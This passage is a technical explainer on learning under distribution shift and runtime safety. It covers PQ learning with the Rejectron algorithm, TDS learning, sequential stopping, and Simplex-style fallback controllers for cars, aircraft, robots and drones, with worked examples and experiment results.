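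Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers trained on eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they took one example that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier at the time, had an error rate of 0.8% on a test that mixed in capital letters, but it misclassified the copies. The researchers then trained a second classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones, and refused to classify inputs that looked new. This simple method made few errors on both tests and refused few familiar letters.

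### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework *PQ learning*, where P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the new ones. The learner receives n inputs from P with their correct answers and n inputs from Q without them. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. For any P and Q, the following must hold with high probability:

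Pr[x ∉ S, for x from P] + Pr[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ F*(x), for x from Q] ≤ ε.

The first term is the refusal rate on familiar inputs from P, and the second is the error rate on new inputs from Q. The definition has to limit refusals because a learner that refused everything would never make an error. It limits them on P, the kind of input the system was built for, because no general limit is possible on Q. If Q contains only unfamiliar inputs, the learner may have to refuse them all.

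The error term is a share of all new inputs, including those the system refuses, so it differs from selective risk. Suppose ε is 1%. If the system answers 20% of the new inputs, up to 5% of its answers may be wrong. If it answers 2%, up to half of its answers may be wrong. To bound selective risk, an operator has to divide ε by the coverage, just as the operator of a proof-gated system has to divide the soundness error by the certification rate.

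### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron is the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose for PQ learning. It considers a fixed class of possible rules and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs that the system would still answer.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
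4. Otherwise, stop, and use h to answer everything that remains.

The paper uses intervals on a line to illustrate the problem. Suppose a machine part fits if its width lies between two unknown limits. In training, parts of 4, 5 and 6 millimetres fit, and parts of 1 and 9 millimetres do not. The classifier h might say that widths from 4 to 6 fit. A rule that accepts everything from just above 1 to just below 9 also agrees with the training data, but it disagrees with h between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9. If many new parts have widths in those two ranges, Rejectron refuses them. Every rule that agrees with the training data gives the same answers elsewhere, so the remaining answers are right.

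The case with no positive examples shows why the learner needs the new inputs. Suppose the training parts have whole-number widths from 1 to 10 millimetres, and none of them fits. The classifier h answers that nothing fits. The true interval could still lie in any gap between two neighbouring training widths, or beyond either end. Of 100 new parts, 40 have widths between 3 and 4, and six lie in each of the other ten regions. With ε at 10%, Rejectron finds that the rule "widths between 3 and 4 fit" disagrees with h on 40 parts, so it refuses those. No remaining rule disagrees with h on more than six parts, so it stops and answers "does not fit" for the other 60. At most six of these answers are wrong, because the true interval can lie in only one region.

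A learner that had not seen the new parts could not have known which gap mattered. It would have had to refuse every width between the training examples, or risk all the new parts falling in a gap where its answer was wrong.

The general argument relies on the correct rule F* being in the class. F* agrees with h on the training data, so it is one of the rules Rejectron considers in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, F* would disagree with it that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron rarely refuses familiar inputs because it never refuses a training example, and a region that contains none of many training examples probably has low probability under P. The shift monitor of Ginsberg and colleagues uses the same kind of disagreement to raise an alarm about the whole sample, whereas Rejectron uses it to select which inputs to refuse.

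### How much data the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because intervals can label two widths in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three widths without the middle one.

Without a shift, a learner's error rate is about d/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rejectron's error rate on Q and refusal rate on P are each about √(d/n), so a 1% rate takes roughly 10,000d training examples instead of 100d. The square root comes from balancing errors against refusals. A smaller ε allows fewer errors but leads to more rounds of refusal, which raises the refusal rate on P to about d/(nε). The sum of ε and d/(nε) is smallest when the two are equal, at ε = √(d/n).

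Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q. In an example like those in their proof, the right answer is "yes" for exactly one number between 1 and 200 and "no" for every other number. The training inputs are 5,000 random numbers from 1 to 40,000, while the new inputs all lie between 1 and 200. The training data will include only about 24 of those 200 numbers, probably not the one whose answer is "yes". If the learner refuses the other 176, it refuses 0.44% of familiar inputs. If it answers "no" to them, it gets 0.5% of new inputs wrong. Without the shift, answering "no" would be wrong for only one input in 40,000.

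A version of the guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. It holds because the attacker has to choose the new inputs before Rejectron decides which to refuse. The system must therefore be able to wait for a batch of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could answer immediately and then run the algorithm once a day to flag suspicious images. This does not work for steering a car, because the car cannot undo a steering decision after acting on it.

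### How many new inputs the system will refuse

PQ learning sets no absolute limit on refusals of new inputs, but there is a relative one. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

refusal rate on Q ≤ refusal rate on P + total variation distance.

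We can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and then, with probability equal to the distance between P and Q, replacing it. The system refuses the resulting input only if it would have refused the original or if the original was replaced.

Suppose a system refuses 1% of familiar inputs, drawn from P, and the total variation distance between P and the distribution of new inputs, Q, is 0.6. The system then refuses at most 61% of new inputs, so it answers at least 39%. If P and Q do not overlap, the limit rises to 101%, so the system may refuse every new input and still satisfy the definition of PQ learning.

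The limit can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise edible mushrooms from 100 equally common species. In use, it meets ten equally common species, nine of them familiar and one new. The distance is 0.91, because the nine familiar species made up only 9% of the training data. If the classifier refuses 1% of familiar inputs, the formula allows refusals of up to 92% of inputs in use. A tighter formula in the same paper accounts for each familiar species being only ten times as common as before, so refusals of familiar species can rise at most tenfold, to 10% of inputs in use. Even if the classifier also refuses every mushroom of the new species, another 10%, it still answers at least 80%.

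Operators usually cannot calculate the distance in advance. The number of samples needed to tell two identical distributions from two that do not overlap grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For inputs described by 100 yes-or-no features, that is about 2⁵⁰ samples, or a million billion. But an operator can measure the refusal rate by running the system on a fresh sample from Q, without knowing the correct answers.

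### Accepting or rejecting a whole distribution

Instead of refusing individual inputs, a learner can decide whether its classifier is fit for the new distribution as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define this approach, known as TDS learning. The learner receives the same data as in PQ learning, then either accepts and supplies a classifier or rejects the new distribution entirely. It must have two properties, which share their names with those of a checker but concern a verdict on a distribution:

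- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on Q, with high probability.
- Completeness: if the inputs in Q have the same distribution as those in P, the learner accepts, with high probability.

One of their algorithms compares simple statistics of the two samples, such as the average of each feature and the average product of each pair, and rejects if any differ too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough of the statistics match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the new ones. For certain classes of rules, this is enough to limit the classifier's errors. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning to numerical predictions and describes an accepted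 classifier as coming with a proof of nearly optimal error. This proof applies to the population as a whole, not to any single answer.

TDS learning suits decisions that cover a whole population. For example, a hospital considering a scan classifier from elsewhere has to decide whether to install it at all. It may also prefer outright rejection to leaving staff with an unpredictable number of refused scans. PQ learning is better if most inputs are familiar and a few are not. In the mushroom example, a TDS learner could reject everything because of the one new species, although the classifier could have handled the other nine.

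The basic definition of TDS learning requires acceptance only when the two distributions are identical, so even a tiny, harmless shift could lead to rejection. *Tolerant* TDS learning also requires acceptance when the total variation distance between them is small. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for both tolerant TDS learning and PQ learning when the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve.

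Computing time was one of the original reasons for TDS learning. Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting rule in a class, which can be intractable even for simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that an easier kind of learning, in which the noise affects only one type of answer, is both necessary and sufficient for PQ learning.

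Rejecting whole distributions is no easier than refusing individual inputs if nothing is known about the training distribution. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that any efficient TDS learner can then be turned into an efficient PQ learner. When a TDS learner rejects, it has detected a difference between the training inputs and the new ones, and the method uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions. It refuses to answer in regions that contain almost only new inputs and answers in regions where the TDS learner accepts. Where new inputs are very rare, it can answer arbitrarily. Both kinds of learning are therefore probably intractable in general, even for rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For these rules, the difficulty disappears if the learner can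 ask for the correct answers to inputs of its choice before it sees the new ones.

### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees allow any change in the inputs, but in their basic form they assume the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same. Like a monitor that checks only inputs, a PQ learner would fail to detect a rise in the tax rate and would apply the old rate to every case.

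Researchers measure how well the old and new answers fit together by the lowest combined error on P and Q that any rule in the class achieves. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that one generally cannot estimate this error without correct answers for the new inputs.

The theory also assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class. If the best rule in the class makes some errors, the guarantee weakens quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if this rule has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

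A larger class is more likely to contain the correct rule, but it also contains more rules that fit the training data and disagree about new inputs, so the system refuses more often. The larger class also has a higher VC dimension, d. For a large neural network, d can be in the millions, and √(d/n) then exceeds 1 unless the training set has at least d examples. The formal guarantee therefore provides little assurance for such networks, although the experiments with handwritten letters suggest that the method can still help.

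Finally, the sample of new inputs has to come from the distribution the system will face. If the inputs shift again after the learner has chosen what to refuse, the guarantee does not hold until the learner has a new sample. A learner can prepare for several distributions by training on a mixture of them, but only if the operator has a sample of each.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals can affect some groups more than others. Their example is commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A PQ learner might refuse to classify many dark-skinned people. The researchers say that PQ learning should not be used in such cases, and that developers should collect more diverse data or sometimes avoid machine learning altogether. They also worry that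 the option to refuse could give developers an excuse not to collect representative data, and that the system could withhold correct answers.

The definition of PQ learning does not prevent refusals from being concentrated in one group. A system that refuses 1% of familiar inputs could be refusing every member of a group that makes up 1% of them. The definition sets no limit on refusals of new inputs, so an operator would have to measure refusal rates for each group separately.

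### Stopping partway through a task

When a system makes a series of decisions, each action affects the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner imitates an expert, such as a human driver. It has recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in a training environment, but only recordings of the situations from the new environment. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where a driver went but not how they moved the steering wheel.

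The learner produces a *policy*, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The researchers require two properties:

- Completeness: in the training environment, the probability that the system stops before finishing the task is at most ε.
- Soundness: in the new environment, the system's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's by at most ε, with the same stopping rule applied to both.

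Applying Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of recordings needed could grow with the square of the number of steps. The researchers' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by judging whole sequences. It finds the policies that match every action the expert took in the training recordings. It then picks one to act and a few others, called *validators*, to check it. The system acts as long as every validator would do the same, and stops at the first disagreement.

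Suppose all the training drives took place on dry roads. One policy that fits them always starts braking 40 metres before a junction, and another brakes earlier if the road has less grip. The two behave identically on dry roads. When the car approaches its first icy junction, the second policy starts braking before the first would, so the system stops before taking an action that the training data cannot justify.

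The danger is that the acting policy departs from the expert before any validator stops it. The expert's own policy would be the ideal validator, but the learner can't identify it among the candidates. SeqRejectron therefore selects a small set of validators that would rarely stop the acting policy later than any one candidate would. To see why a small set is enough, suppose 21 candidates are drawn at random from the same pool, and each would stop the acting policy at their first disagreement. Each candidate is equally likely to be the only one to stop it first, so if 20 of them serve as validators, they stop it later than the remaining candidate would at most 1 time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. A result from game theory turns this into a guarantee that holds for every candidate, including the expert. The number of validators does not depend on the length of the task.

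With n recordings from each environment and |Π| possible policies, the stopping rate in training and the excess loss in the new environment (as a share of the maximum possible loss) are both about √(log|Π|/n). This rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The result applies to policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. For policies that choose partly at random, SeqRejectron adds up small differences between the acting policy and each validator and stops when the total exceeds a set limit, which requires more data.

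As in PQ learning, the system may stop very often in the new environment. The limit on its stopping rate is again the rate in training plus a total variation distance, but the distance is now between whole sequences of situations, so small differences can add up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of bringing a situation that never occurred in training, about 87% of 200-step journeys will include at least one. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift can make the system stop in nearly every episode.

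### The cost of stopping

The soundness condition counts costs only until the system stops. Goel and colleagues illustrate their approach with a self-driving car that has trained on dry, sunny roads, meets a blizzard and "safely pulls over". But pulling over on an icy road is itself a manoeuvre, and the theory covers neither how the car does it nor what happens next. A car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway satisfies the condition, as does one that reaches a lay-by. If a car stops on half its journeys in a new city and one stop in 50 causes a collision, there is one collision per 100 journeys that the condition does not count as a cost.

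A system that imitates a safe driver until it stops can still be unsafe. An expert can safely pull out to overtake a lorry because they will complete the manoeuvre. A system that copies the first half perfectly and then stops leaves the car on the wrong side of the road.

The researchers also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the system stops. They measure performance over the whole task, including the part the expert completes. They assume that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which is plausible in a simulator but much less so when the expert is a driver who has stopped watching the road.

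They tested handover in five simulated tasks, using a practical approximation of SeqRejectron. The table shows how far handover closed the performance gap between the expert and a system that never stops.

| Task | Change from training | Episodes handed over in training | Gap closed after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
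| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 1.6% | 51% |

These results show that the system can detect when the expert is needed and rarely hands over under familiar conditions, but not that it can do much of the new task itself. The expert had trained in both environments, so handing every episode over to it at the start would have closed the whole gap. In the pendulum task, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the acting policy in 96% of episodes after the shift, which suggests that the expert handled much of the task. Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only in that task. In the other four, simpler rules such as random choice did about as well.

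Some handovers came too late. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start of an episode, handing over closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed resembled those in training. In Space Invaders with a different version of the expert, handing over late scored lower than letting the original policy continue.

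## Falling back to a simpler verified controller

If a car's AI controller has no command with an acceptable certificate, another controller has to take over, because the car is still moving. Leaving the steering wheel and pedals as they are is also an action, and at 20 metres per second the car travels 2 metres every tenth of a second.

The best-known design for this is the *Simplex architecture*. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from the same university, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A Simplex system has three parts:

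- The *advanced controller* normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network.
- The *baseline controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe, provided it takes over in time.
- The *decision module* is a small trusted program that determines which of the two is in control. It plays the part of the checker.

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

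### Why the AI controller needs no proof

A state can be safe now and still make an accident unavoidable. A car 10 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second has not hit anything, but it cannot brake hard enough to stop. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state *admissible* if it violates no safety condition. The decision module needs a narrower set, the *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on.

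Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states that meets two conditions. It contains no unsafe state, and whenever the baseline controller acts in a state in R, the next state is also in R. The safety argument then goes as follows:

1. The system starts in R.
2. At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would lead to. It allows the command only if that state is in R.
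3. Otherwise the baseline controller acts, and the next state is in R by definition.
4. The system therefore never leaves R, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works. It would hold even if the controller issued random commands, so a shift that makes the AI worse at driving does not make the car unsafe, as long as the predictions about the car remain right. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) makes a similar argument for systems that cannot observe their full state. It assumes a safety case whose probability of being invalid is at most η, whichever permitted generator proposes the actions.

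The decision module also requires a weaker certificate than a proof that the command is correct. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) points out that a control command can be safe to execute even if nobody can determine whether it is correct, as long as the system remains recoverable afterwards. Suppose an AI driver moves slightly to the left for reasons that no specification captures. The decision module only has to check that the car could still stop safely a tenth of a second later, not whether the move was a good idea. Many correct commands that cannot be proven correct can pass this test.

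The decision module still blocks some correct commands because R depends on what the baseline controller can do. If the baseline can only brake, the module will block a swerve around an obstacle that is too close to stop for, even if the swerve would succeed.

Sha illustrates the general idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. An unusual list can therefore delay the answer but cannot make it wrong. This is a proof-gated system with an ideal fallback, because the slow program can do everything the fast one does.

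Aircraft use the same principle. Sha describes the Boeing 777 as having a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had then been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Confidence in the secondary controller comes largely from experience rather than the formal proof that Simplex ideally requires.

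The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter protects against errors by a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with stored terrain data. It takes over only when waiting longer would make a crash hard to avoid, then returns control to the pilot. It is designed to take over late because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would be of little use.

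### When the switch must come

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its baseline controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and there is a delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes act. If the speed is v, the delay t and the deceleration a, the car needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres

to stop. The decision module must therefore switch to the baseline controller when the obstacle is 42 metres away. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 2 + 80 = 82 metres.

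| Switching distance | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | Stops just in time | Hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s |
| 82 m | Stops with 40 m to spare | Stops just in time |

The 82-metre rule is safe on both roads, but it interrupts safe driving on the dry one. If the AI driver planned to start braking gently at 60 metres, at about 3.4 metres per second squared, the simpler controller would take over every time the car approached a queue. The 42-metre rule avoids this, but on the wet road the decision module would approve commands after a safe stop had become impossible.

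The distance to the switching point also limits how long the AI controller can search for a certificate. With 60 metres of clear dry road, the car can continue at a constant speed for 18 metres, or 0.9 seconds, before it must switch. If the prover finds a certificate in that time, the car doesn't need the fallback. On the wet road, the car passed the switching point 22 metres ago.

These figures assume that the car does not speed up during the delay. If the AI controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for that tenth of a second, the car would need 43.2 metres on the dry road. Phan and colleagues give three ways to allow for changes before the next check. Engineers can shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one step, simulate the proposed command for one step, or calculate every state the system could reach in one step. The last method suits systems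 whose behaviour is not fully predictable.

The decision module also has to check the state often enough. If the total delay were one second instead of a tenth, the stopping distances would rise to 60 and 100 metres. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, write that engineers must prove that the module samples the state often enough to react to a growing risk, and that the system returns to a lower level of risk within a set time after the switch. They show how to generate both proofs automatically.

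### Barrier certificates

One formula gives the recoverable region for a car braking in a straight line, but the region is much harder to find for many other systems. If the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, standard methods can produce a baseline controller and a decision module. No direct method exists for nonlinear systems in general.

A *barrier certificate* is a formula that separates recoverable states from unsafe ones. For the braking car, with d as the distance to the obstacle and the delay left out, one such formula is

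B = v²/(2a) − d.

If the car has gone past the obstacle's position, d is negative and B is positive. While the car brakes, the remaining stopping distance and the gap shrink at the same rate, so B does not change. If B is zero or less when braking starts, it stays zero or less, and the car cannot hit the obstacle. The decision module only has to calculate B for the state one step ahead.

This takes very little computing time. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the guarantee is only as accurate as the certificate, and that a restrictive certificate makes the system switch too early.

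### Checking the backup plan at run time

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the baseline controller in advance. Their decision module checks a complete backup plan before every command:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The baseline controller proposes further commands that would bring the system to safety afterwards. For a car, these might steer it to the roadside and stop it.
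3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the system stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever, the module stores the sequence and executes the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command from the last sequence that passed.

If the system starts with one safe sequence, it always has a backup plan, so it stays safe even if both controllers are wrong.

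Mehmood and colleagues call a decision module *correct* if it accepts only permanently safe sequences and *optimal* if it accepts exactly those sequences. These properties correspond to soundness and completeness. A module that rejected everything would be correct, but the system would follow its first backup plan forever. The advanced controller is certain to keep control only if every command it issues is recoverable, the module is optimal, and the baseline controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists. The baseline controller is in effect a prover, so when it fails to find a continuation, the module can reject a recoverable command.

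In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected a proposed sequence ten times and used a stored one instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a scenario with seven robots, checking a sequence took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop even with random disturbances, while the robots chose a new command every 300 milliseconds.

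The other simulation involved F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. The baseline controller used neural networks that compressed a collision-avoidance table of hundreds of gigabytes, and it was designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, whereas Black-Box Simplex kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft moved in something like a roundabout without being programmed to.

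Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes, with a separation of 1,600 feet.

A margin of half a foot is adequate only if the predictions are almost perfect. The aircraft simulation was deterministic, but a real system would have to allow for wind, sensor errors and differences between the model and the aircraft. Computing time is another constraint. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating a minute of flight by 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on a single processor. The system chose a new strategy every two seconds. If a check does not finish in time, the aircraft follow the stored plan, which keeps them safe but does not bring them closer to their destinations.

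### Returning control and retraining the AI

In the original Simplex architecture, the baseline controller keeps control after a switch until somebody re-enables the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex retrains the neural network while the baseline controller is running, then automatically returns control to the network.

The decision module needs a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away, or it might switch back and forth constantly. In one experiment, a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second had to reach a target among obstacles. When the rover was at full speed, the baseline controller took over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It gave control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which ruled out another switch for at least four steps.

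While the baseline controller is running, the neural network keeps proposing commands, but the system does not execute them. A simulation predicts each command's effect, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The network can change freely because the safety argument does not depend on it.

The rover used its baseline controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without any safety system, from the same 1,000 starting positions before and after retraining. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970, and the number that entered an unrecoverable state fell from 100 to 8. The rest ran out of time. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, presumably because those concentrated on situations the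 rover had met.

A safety system that silently corrects an AI controller during training can leave it dependent on the corrections. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the researchers trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with a safe one before the network learned from it. These networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that received a penalty for their own unrecoverable commands issued none.

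A simulated artificial pancreas comes closer to a case of distribution shift. It delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and its baseline controller turns the insulin off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the neural network because a controller may also perform badly when a real patient differs from the model used in training. The network triggered the fallback to the baseline controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

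This experiment does not show that retraining works when the model of the patient is wrong. The decision module and the retraining both used simulations, and the researchers left differences between the model and the real system to future work. The fallback, turning off the insulin, prevents further overdosing but cannot bring down high blood sugar after a meal.

The main differences between the four designs are as follows.

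| Design | What engineers prove in advance | What the module checks at each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | The baseline controller works throughout its recoverable region | The next state is in the region | Finding the region |
| Barrier-certificate Simplex | A formula separates recoverable and unsafe states | The value of the formula one step ahead | A restrictive formula causes early switches |
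| Black-Box Simplex | The decision module accepts only safe sequences | The complete backup plan | Finishing the check in time |
| Neural Simplex | The same as for the original Simplex | The next state, and whether to return control | Retraining needs an accurate simulation |

### A fallback that works without the cameras

The decision module needs the system's state to determine whether that state is recoverable. If it locates obstacles with the same neural network as the AI driver, a snowstorm can cause errors in both. The baseline controller may have the same problem. For example, a drone whose vision system has failed can still land, but it might land on a busy road.

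Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), plan in advance for losing the information that a system's vision normally provides. They look for *recovery regions*, where the system can stay safe without that information. A drone on the ground in an empty field is in such a region because it doesn't need to see obstacles while stationary.

Their controller uses *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step it makes one plan to pursue the task and a fallback plan to reach a recovery region using only simple measurements that remain reliable, such as speed. Both plans start with the same command, so if the vision fails after that command, the controller can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

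This requirement changes how the system behaves even when its vision works. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road and could land safely on either side but not on the road itself. It slowed down before the road and crossed only after it found a way to reach the far side without vision. Another drone, which looked for a fallback plan only after its vision failed, came down on the road.

A monitor decides when to abandon the vision system. It uses an anomaly score, and conformal prediction sets the threshold using runs in which the vision failed. If the engineers accept a risk δ and have recorded n failures, then

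Pr[safe throughout] ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where D is the total variation distance between the recorded failures and those that occur in use. With δ at 8% and 49 recorded failures, the system is safe with a probability of at least 90% if D is zero. If D is 0.3, the guarantee falls to 60%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot put a tight limit on D without further assumptions. The fallback plan can cope with arbitrarily bad vision, but the guarantee that it will start in time depends on having seen similar failures before.

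The researchers tested the method with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's position. In 20 demonstration runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time. The researchers then calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more. With the overall risk limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in these tests. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked to a stop would otherwise have ended in failure.

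The fallback in this test was easy to define because an aircraft on a runway can stop. The method also does not let the system resume normal operation after a failure, so a brief loss of vision ends the task.

A monitor that predicts danger directly, like the one by Lin and colleagues, could trigger a fallback without first deciding whether the inputs are unusual. But their monitor missed some safety violations even after retraining, and the Simplex safety argument holds only if the system switches to the fallback every time it needs to.

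### Letting the safety layer use AI

A safety layer that ignores all AI outputs can be very cautious. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, detects obstacles by applying a simple geometric method to data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method.Rising with distance, this minimum height limits how fast the car can travel and still be guaranteed to stop in time.

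Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The method would find every obstacle at least 0.62 metres tall at 42 metres, but at 82 metres it would guarantee to find only those at least 1.02 metres tall. To keep the same protection on the wet road as on the dry one, the car would have to slow from 20 to about 14 metres per second so that it could stop within 42 metres.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use one AI output, the position of the lane markings. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles further away. Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may make an emergency stop for an obstacle the car would have passed.

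The researchers prove that this does not weaken the original guarantee if neither lane detection nor the AI's obstacle detection uses the other's output. The guarantee covers cases where only the AI's obstacle detection fails. They do not let the safety layer use any output that also feeds into the AI's obstacle detector, because one error could then disable both.

In simulations, the researchers made the AI miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the AI alone, but stopped every time with either safety design. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, there were no collisions, but Perception Simplex completed one of ten runs, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex. In a separate test, the safety layer sent its detection of the obstacle to the AI's planner so that the planner could find another route. The car then completed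 29 of 39 runs in which the obstacle was in its lane.

Distribution shift is a serious problem for this design because it can make several AI outputs fail together. Lane and obstacle detection may share the same cameras, and snow could impair both even if neither uses the other's output. Suppose both fail, and each error has a 50% chance of spreading along any connection to a later component. By the paper's formulas, the system then has a 75% chance of failing with the AI alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues say that neither safety design's guarantees cover this case. Their main tests used clear daylight and good roads, and assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection.

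### Safe regions for the current conditions

If the car in the braking example can tell whether the road is wet, it can also respond to a changing environment by using 42 metres on a dry road and 82 metres on a wet one. Jäger and colleagues apply this idea to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. Before the robot sets out, they divide the possible path curvatures into small ranges and calculate a safe region for each. As it drives, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and looks up the corresponding regions. If the estimate covers several ranges, the state must be in the safe region for every one of them. A car that was unsure whether the road was wet would therefore use 82 metres.

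The robot can also choose among several verified baseline controllers. A command is acceptable if at least one of them could recover from the resulting state, so the AI controller has more freedom than it would with any single one. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than a tenth of the time between commands. The hard calculations happen beforehand, which avoids much of the delay that can affect Black-Box Simplex.

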